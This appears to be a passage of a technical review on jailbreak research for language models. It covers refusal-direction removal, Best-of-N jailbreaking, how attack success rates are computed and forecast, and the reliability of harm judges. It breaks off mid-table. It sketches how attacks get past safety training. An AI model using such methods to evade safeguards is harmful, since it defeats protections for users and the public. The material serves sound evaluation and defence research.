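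Li and colleagues applied the remedy during pretraining. In addition to their experiment with an artificial world of drugs, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary web text, with the same kind of safety verdict inserted after about every 100 words. The text stopped after an unsafe verdict. The model was therefore trained to check what it had just written long before it was trained as an assistant. It resisted prefilling and GCG better than a model with the usual pretraining, and better than one whose developers had filtered and rewritten unsafe text. The method changes the entire pretraining run, and nobody has yet shown that it works at the scale of a commercial model.

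Fixes that act directly on internal directions have been less successful. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments, the researchers tried to restore refusals after a forced opening by adding the harm direction back during the reply. The best settings made the model refuse 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also 40% to 50% of harmless ones. The same direction had detected the attacks perfectly. A direction can therefore be accurate for detecting harm but imprecise for controlling refusal, which makes it more promising for monitoring than for steering, at least in this small model. *HARC* instead uses training to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

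### Larger models and models that reason

Most of this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, many of them released in 2023 or 2024. Researchers need the weights to measure or change internal states, and small models require less computing power to study. Wei and colleagues tested leading commercial systems but could only observe their replies. Arditi and colleagues included models of up to 72 billion parameters but cautioned that their findings might not apply to larger or proprietary models.

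Some newer models behave differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) looked for a single refusal direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Removing the direction found at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. Removing another direction, averaged over the model's written reasoning, eliminated 88% of refusals but reduced the output to nonsense.

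A likely reason is that a reasoning model can also use its written reasoning to decide whether to refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested this by steering internal states and reasoning separately. Steering had less effect when the original reasoning was kept than when the model could rewrite it while being steered. Inserting reasoning from a steered run also made the model more likely to comply, even with the steering switched off. The model's reasoning may therefore still lead it to refuse after an attacker suppresses one internal signal, but an attacker can also try to influence that reasoning. GPT-Red's most distinctive prompt injections took a similar approach by imitating the defender's own reasoning.

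## How attempts are turned into a success rate

Some of the attack success rates (ASRs) in the earlier sections are the percentage of individual attempts that succeed, and others are the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds within a budget. The same model can have an ASR of 10% under the first rule and almost 100% under the second.

### What a success rate estimates

An ASR describes what happened in one test, but readers usually want to know something more general, such as which of two models is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a medical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients, but doctors care about it because it estimates future patients' chance of surviving that long.

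An ASR is likewise an estimate of a probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, what counts as success, and the attacker's access and resources. It also depends on how the researchers combine several attempts into one result. Suppose a developer has told a model never to name four flowers, and a tester tries three prompts once for each flower:

| | Rose | Lily | Tulip | Daisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
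| Prompt A | works | works | fails | fails |
| Prompt B | fails | works | works | fails |
| Prompt C | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Four of the 12 attempts (33%) succeed. The best single prompt works for 50% of the flowers, and at least one prompt works for 75% of them. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "top-1" ASR means the second kind in the GPTFuzzer paper and the third kind in another study. The best prompt may work for less than 50% of new flowers, because the tester picked it after seeing the results.

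They set two conditions for a fair comparison of ASRs:

- **Conceptual coherence.** The probabilities behind the two ASRs must be worth comparing. Two-year survival on a new drug and three-year survival on an old one are not, however many patients the trials include.
- **Measurement validity.** Each ASR must be an accurate estimate of its probability. It won't be if the judge mislabels replies or the test requests aren't really harmful.

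A test of statistical significance accounts only for chance variation, so it can't fix a comparison that fails either condition. Comparisons between types of harm often lack coherence. If a model has a higher ASR for fraud than for hate speech, the fraud requests in the test set may have been easier.

### One attempt or at least one of many

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

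1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose two models each have an ASR of 10% on one attempt. For the first model, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, so the ASR rises to 65% with ten attempts per request and 99.5% with fifty. For the second, one request in ten always works and the rest never do, so the ASR is still 10% after fifty attempts. The one-attempt rate is a reasonable guide to how often people who ask once will get a harmful reply, but it doesn't show that an attacker who keeps trying would succeed on far more requests with the first model.

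*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test of defences on Google's Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. A defence in which the model checks its own input stopped 99.8% of attempts, while a separate filter stopped only 95.6%. Yet the self-check failed at least once on 12 requests, and the filter on 10. The percentages imply that the filter let through more than 400 attempts across its 10 requests, while the self-check let through only about 20 across its 12.

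In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application based on GPT-4o to see how success rates vary between attacks. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. A single trial would have recorded each attack only as a success or a failure. The researchers' attack generator improved more when they refined it using the measured rates than when they used single outcomes.

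The formula also requires each attempt to sample a new reply. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to give its most likely reply each time, so the 100 attempts were in effect one. They recommend checking for this error by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio doesn't always indicate the error, since a filter may return the same standard refusal every time.

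Researchers who have stored their attempts can calculate the ASR for any smaller budget. If k of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the probability that N of them, chosen at random, include a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, a budget of ten would include at least one success 19% of the time. This makes it possible to compare a study that allowed 100 attempts with one that allowed ten.

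### When one method gets more attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation reached an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues, who invented the method, sampled eight replies per request at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge to assess. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and generated a single reply.

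With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two ASRs therefore estimate different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the suffixes that GCG produces as it runs. This would equalize the number of replies but not the amount of computation.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 replies for each request at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% for nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, which makes sampling more random. A higher temperature lowered the success probability of many requests and raised that of others from almost zero to slightly more. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but 49 attempts are often enough to produce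 a success even when the probability is small. The new results suggest that most of the vulnerability Huang and colleagues had attributed to certain settings came from combining more random sampling with many attempts.

The other case study is about a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they sent the unmodified request only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this baseline succeeded on 31% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% is not a good estimate of how unsafe the model is. The result does show that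 when a jailbreak gets 50 attempts, the baseline should get the same number.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on repeated sampling. A program makes random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters or changing capitals, while keeping it readable. It sends the altered request to the target, and a judge checks whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the program makes new random changes to the original request. It stops at the first harmful reply or after N attempts. Unlike PAIR, it doesn't use earlier replies to choose the next attempt, so all the attempts can run at once.

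"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark on leading models of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unmodified requests when asked once. With Best-of-N, it complied with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50% and 89%, and the run with 100 attempts cost $9. The researchers read every reply that the judge had flagged, which was important because so many attempts give the judge many chances to flag a reply by mistake.

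With 500 attempts on three leading models, Best-of-N's random changes raised the ASR to between 24% and 68%, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for resending the unmodified request. Plain resampling is therefore a much weaker attack on some models than it was on Llama 2 7B Chat. Most of the altered prompts that worked were not reliable jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues resent them, only about 30% of the replies were harmful.

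The ASR grew steadily over several orders of magnitude, roughly following a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

A curve through the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a b of about 0.28. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −log(ASR), and 1,000 attempts would give an ASR of about 62%.

This slow growth is surprising because the failure rate for any one request, (1 − p)ᴷ, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to the spread of p across requests. Suppose a test set has four equal groups of requests, with p at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The overall ASR is 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each group's ASR goes from about 10% to nearly 100% within a hundredfold increase in attempts, but this rise starts later for groups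 with lower p, so the overall ASR grows slowly.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. In the Best-of-N data, most models had such a tail of very hard requests. Llama 3 8B did not, because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, and the ASR against it rose faster than a power law.

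### Predicting large budgets from small ones

Developers want to know what an attacker could achieve with 10,000 attempts without running them all. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR for text at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models.

With smaller samples, the main difficulty is requests that never succeed during the test. A request with a success probability p of 0.003 per attempt has a 74% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 95% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. If all 100 attempts fail, the observed success rate is 0, and a naive forecast that uses this rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts K.

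Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole distribution of p. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes for each request, and use its shape near zero, α, to extend the measured ASR from n attempts to N:

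ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^α

If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, forecasts for ten times as many attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The largest error was about six points. The average error rose from about 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

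Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random text changes on one attempt. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the attacker model. Results reported for only one number of attempts can therefore mislead readers about which attack is best at another.

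In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself. Biroli attacked small open models with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 requests, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. The exponent for the share of requests still unbroken rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, and showed no sign of settling. On two Qwen models, a forecast that allows for this drift, fitted to 100 variations, typically missed the unbroken share at larger budgets by a factor of 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method missed it by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

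For the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts diverged only once the expected share of unbroken requests was below 0.1%. Below that level, even doubling the share changes the ASR by less than 0.1 percentage points. Which forecast is right matters more to a developer who needs to know when the last few requests will be broken than to someone comparing headline ASRs.

Some researchers also reported that growth eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on every other request, the remaining failures come from the single hardest one, whose failure rate falls exponentially. When Biroli drew subsets of different sizes from the same data, the exponential stage began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

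### Predicting failures that no test has found

After release, a model may answer billions of prompts, many more than any test includes. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to use a small set of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt in a larger set would be.

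Jones and colleagues start with the probability that each test prompt produces a particular harmful output. Anyone with access to token probabilities can calculate this directly, so it is informative even when the output never appears. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that in this range the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in the score. They fit a line and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

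In effect, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for the worst prompt is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, in 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% in 100,000.

The experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%. In a smaller test, they sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked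 for a keyword from the correct instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

An error of a factor of ten is large for a safety decision, but a forecast that far off is still useful if the alternative is to assume that a failure absent from the test will never happen. The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The forecasts for Best-of-N apply only to one attack, one target and one judge. None of these forecasts covers better attacks invented later.

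### How test size affects uncertainty

With a small set of requests, the measured ASR can differ a lot from the true rate by chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true ASR, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. This method assumes that the requests are a random sample of the goals of interest.

| Requests tested | Observed ASR of 0% | Observed ASR of 10% | Observed ASR of 50% |
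|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–7% | 4–21% | 37–63% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 6–17% | 40–60% |
| 400 | 0–1% | 7–13% | 45–55% |
| 1,000 | 0–0.4% | 8–12% | 47–53% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many requests. More attempts at the same requests are no substitute. In the earlier example, one request in ten always works on the model. A tester who makes 100 attempts at each of 100 requests has 10,000 results, and treating them as independent would give an interval of 9.4% to 10.6%. But each request gives the same result every time, so the tester has only 100 independent results, and the correct interval is 6% to 17%.

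Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. Hughes and colleagues calculated theirs by reshuffling the attempts within each request, which shows only how much luck affects the order of successes. For the 78% ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interval that treats the 159 requests as a sample runs from 71% to 84%. Feng and colleagues propose an interval for their forecasts that allows for uncertainty in α but treats the measured ASR at the smaller budget as exact.

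### What a usable report contains

Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers then can't tell whether two reported rates are comparable, and usually can't correct them later unless the researchers kept detailed records.

A usable result might read: "The attack succeeded on 24 of 100 requests (95% interval 17–33%) within 50 attempts each, at temperature 1, with text-only access, for $40." A defender can compare these conditions with a real attacker's resources. The report should also state whether the budget includes the queries used to develop the attack, since a method may use thousands of queries to find one prompt and then count a single attempt. Repeated runs are also necessary for attacks that involve training or random search, since results varied widely between runs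 in Beutel and colleagues' experiments.

Results for each request are especially valuable because they let readers recalculate the ASR for other budgets and see whether failures are concentrated or widespread. They also help readers judge whether a difference between two attacks is due to chance. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and attack B succeeds on 60 of the same 100. The overall ASRs don't show how many requests both attacks succeeded on, which affects how strong the evidence is that B is better. If B succeeded on every request that A did plus ten more, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If B alone succeeded on 25 requests and A alone succeeded on 15, a gap at least as large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

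## Which requests and replies count as harmful

Harmless test requests and mislabelled replies are common, and they can distort success rates enough to change which of two models looks safer.

### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues compared jailbreak methods using ten requests in each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the requests and found that answering many of them would not violate those policies under any reasonable reading. Requests in the adult-content category, for instance, asked for tips on using dating apps and an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

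All ten requests in the political-activities category were compared with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a campaign. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category, with success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the sample replies, Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy.

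Harmless requests raise the baseline attack success rate (ASR), which is measured without any jailbreak. In this benchmark, the overall baseline was as high as 52%, for Vicuna 7B, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories. If 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, a model that answers only those 30 has behaved perfectly but has a baseline ASR of 30%. A model that also refused harmless requests, such as those for dating advice, would have a lower ASR and look safer.

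Other test sets have different flaws. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, ask for bomb-making instructions. A request in another set asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench contain more near-duplicates than equally large samples of school maths problems. It also criticises many of their requests for announcing a bad intention and repeating alarming words, which a real attacker would avoid. A model that reacts mainly to such words could do well on these tests and still be easy to misuse.

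Some answers are also easy to find without a language model. For *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), one of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. The researcher found answers to 10 of the requests from AdvBench, 11 of those from MaliciousInstruct, another common set, and none of the HarmBench requests that came with their own background text, such as a description of a particular person to deceive.

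### Four kinds of judge

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 39 used safety classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 used refusal-phrase matching and 13 used human judges. Some used more than one method.

**Refusal-phrase matching** counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot". It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. But a reply can avoid every phrase and still be useless, and the list that Zou and colleagues used for GCG includes "never" and "is not", which can easily occur in a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target generates could alter the ASR by up to 30%, probably because a longer reply is more likely to contain a listed phrase.

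**Safety classifiers** are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Some, including OpenAI's moderation service, take only the reply as input. They can flag a refusal that mentions bombs and miss dangerous instructions written in neutral language. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, also take the request as input.

**Model judges** are general language models that receive the reply, usually the request, and often a written rubric. They can apply almost any definition of success, but their verdicts depend on the model, the wording of the rubric and the score cutoff for success.

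**People** usually provide the labels that researchers use to check the other judges. Human labeling is slow and expensive, and labelers don't always agree. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), two people sorted the same replies into six categories and agreed on 85% of the replies from one model and 79% from another.

### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

By early 2024, papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different evaluation setups, according to Mazeika and colleagues. They created HarmBench as a common standard, with 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. They fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens and trained a version of Llama 2 13B to judge them. Many earlier judges failed their tests on unusual cases, such as a reply that refuses and then complies, or a harmful text that answers a different request.

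Mazeika and colleagues then ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. None of the attacks worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one. Robustness differed a lot between model families but did not increase with size within a family, which suggests that training matters more than size.

StrongREJECT, published the same month, deals with replies that don't refuse but are of no use to an attacker. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. Their own judge is a language model that decides whether a reply refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is rescaled to between 0 and 1:

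score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies. The table shows five of the judges. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

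| Judge | Average score minus human score | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Rubric from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Phrase matching tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks in two tests where the model had no reason to refuse. One test used Dolphin, a model without safety training, and the other used GPT-4o on harmless exam questions. In both, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

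Newer judges have since outperformed both StrongREJECT's rubric and the HarmBench classifier. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92% of replies in the first set and 95% in the second, compared with 90% and 93% for StrongREJECT's rubric. The HarmBench classifier reached 88% on the first set. JADES's developers had built the first set, which could have favoured their method, but JADES also came first on the second.

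### How judge errors change a success rate

Even the best of these judges makes enough mistakes to distort a low success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For a test with one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

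expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

False positives distort the reported ASR most for the safest models, because attacks on them rarely succeed. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, within the 4% to 6% that Mu measured for JADES. The reported ASR is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. If better training halves the true rate to 1%, the reported ASR falls only to 5.9%. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, the reported ASR would be 47.5%, close to the true rate.

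A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But this correction is sensitive to small errors in the FPR when the true rate is low. If the reported ASR is 6.7% and the researcher takes the FPR to be 6% instead of 5%, the estimate falls from 2% to 0.8%.

Error rates can also vary between target models, and it isn't enough for the judge to have the same overall accuracy on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes:

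| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |

If a judge misses more of model A's harmful replies and wrongly flags more of model B's harmless ones, A will look safer even when the two models are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published test of one jailbreak in which something similar may have happened. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

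False positives also accumulate when an attacker gets many attempts. Biroli had two judges score the same replies. The HarmBench classifier counted 0.3% of them as successes, and the other judge counted 4.4%. On the 20 hardest requests, the more lenient judge wrongly counted about 1.4% of the replies as successes, and these mistakes made up nearly all the successes it reported. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, a request that the model always handles safely has a 76% chance of being counted as broken within 100 attempts.

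*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the largest human check of this problem. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's small fine-tuned judge had scored as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless replies. The judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On replies to unaltered requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

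These results look much worse than Mu's because every harmless reply in the sample had already fooled one judge. The other judges tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them did not solve the problem. The sample shows how judges perform on difficult replies rather than typical ones, but attacks that make thousands of attempts produce many difficult replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged replies needs only one harmful reply to count as a success. It also doesn't apply to the original Best-of-N results, because Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply.

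Judges can also make a model look safer than it is. Bin Safi had eight language models sort the same 900 replies from Qwen2.5-7B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figures came from three judges with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which mostly labelled compliant replies as evasive. They often did this when the harmful information came in a story or a historical account.

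Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance in 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B, but agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of labels. This agreement means little because the reference judge labelled 72% of the replies as refusals, so a judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which would show that a judge never found compliance without any human labelling. The reference judge probably missed some compliance too. In a sample of the Qwen replies, people found compliance in an estimated 27%, while the reference judge found it in 17%.

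### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan and colleagues also reviewed how researchers decide what counts as harmful. Of the 76 papers, only five developed their own definition, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the decision to the judge model, and 23 gave no definition, with some overlap between these groups. Many published success rates therefore depend on criteria that the researchers never stated.

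Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice matters. They used the 520 AdvBench requests to attack Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with GCG suffixes and once by removing the refusal direction. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies to the GCG attack by hand and counted 48 as successes. The search for suffixes was much shorter than usual, which probably helps explain the low rates. The GPT-4o judges in the table used four rubrics from published papers.

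| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
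| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The reported ASR ranges from 1.9% to 7.7%, although all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The 112 replies on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 successes. Refusal-phrase matching illustrates the error formula. It wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the failures as successes, but this raised the combined ASR for the two models from 4.6% to 6.5%.

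Llama 2 was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less than half as vulnerable according to OpenAI's moderation service. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six judges put them within one percentage point of each other.

The two judges erred for different reasons. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation service flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator had counted as failures. Phrase matching identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the moderation service showed a statistically significant difference between the models.

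Changing the cutoff had a similar effect. When one GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the combined attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% if only the top score counted, as in some papers.

Under every judge, removing the refusal direction worked better than the GCG attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge is therefore unlikely to reverse a difference that large, but it can easily change which of two models scores higher when they are only a few points apart.

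The human labels came from one annotator, who wrote the criteria after a trial on other replies. Another person might have labelled some of the 112 disputed replies differently, and with only 48 successes, a few different labels would change each judge's measured accuracy. The experiment used one set of English requests and two small models that were old by 2026. The four rubrics differed in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding written criteria. The prompt for Llama Guard left out its official list of harm categories, which may have affected its results.

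### Compliance or plausible harm

Some of these disagreements come from errors, such as flagging a refusal as harmful because it mentions a bomb. Others come from different views of what an attack has to achieve.

Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to. For example, if the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, the code doesn't have to run. They chose this rule to separate the effect of safety training from the model's general ability. Under a rule that required working code, a weak model would look safe because it programs badly, and a more capable model with the same safety training would look more dangerous.

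Souly and colleagues judge a reply by whether it gives an attacker useful information. A reply that agrees enthusiastically but contains nothing specific is as useless as a refusal, so both should score zero. They have good evidence that the distinction between agreeing and being useful matters, since some jailbreaks that prevent refusals also make the answers worse.

Wan and colleagues judged replies differently depending on the request. For weapons, hacking and other serious harms, a reply counted as a success if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be able to cause harm, so an obvious joke counted as a failure. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and the moderation service flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier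 did not count it as misinformation. In another case, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, which the annotator counted as a failure.

Compliance is the better measure for a developer comparing two versions of a model's safety training, because it depends less on how capable the model is. However, it overstates the danger. StrongREJECT estimates danger better, but it rates whether a reply is specific and convincing without checking that it is correct, so a confident wrong answer can score highly. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score does not show that the model gives an attacker anything new.

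Checking whether an answer would work requires expertise that annotators often lack. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge a piece of code but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. For the most dangerous subjects, the annotators would have to be specialists.

Written rules also leave room for interpretation. Bin Safi had to decide, for example, whether a model refuses or evades when it is asked how to steal card data and explains how to protect it. Classifying such replies as evasions added 8.9 percentage points to the share of replies that one judge counted as non-refusals. The share counted as compliance barely changed over the whole series of such decisions. Bin Safi therefore recommends reporting both shares.

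### How instructions shape the results

The person who sets up a red-teaming exercise also influences its results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Some instructions were only to make the model behave badly, while others named a particular risk and listed its subcategories. Some included complete examples of attacks.

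To measure the effect, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each set, refined them with PAIR and used them on five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. A single model judged the replies, and 20,812 attacks produced usable results.

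| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
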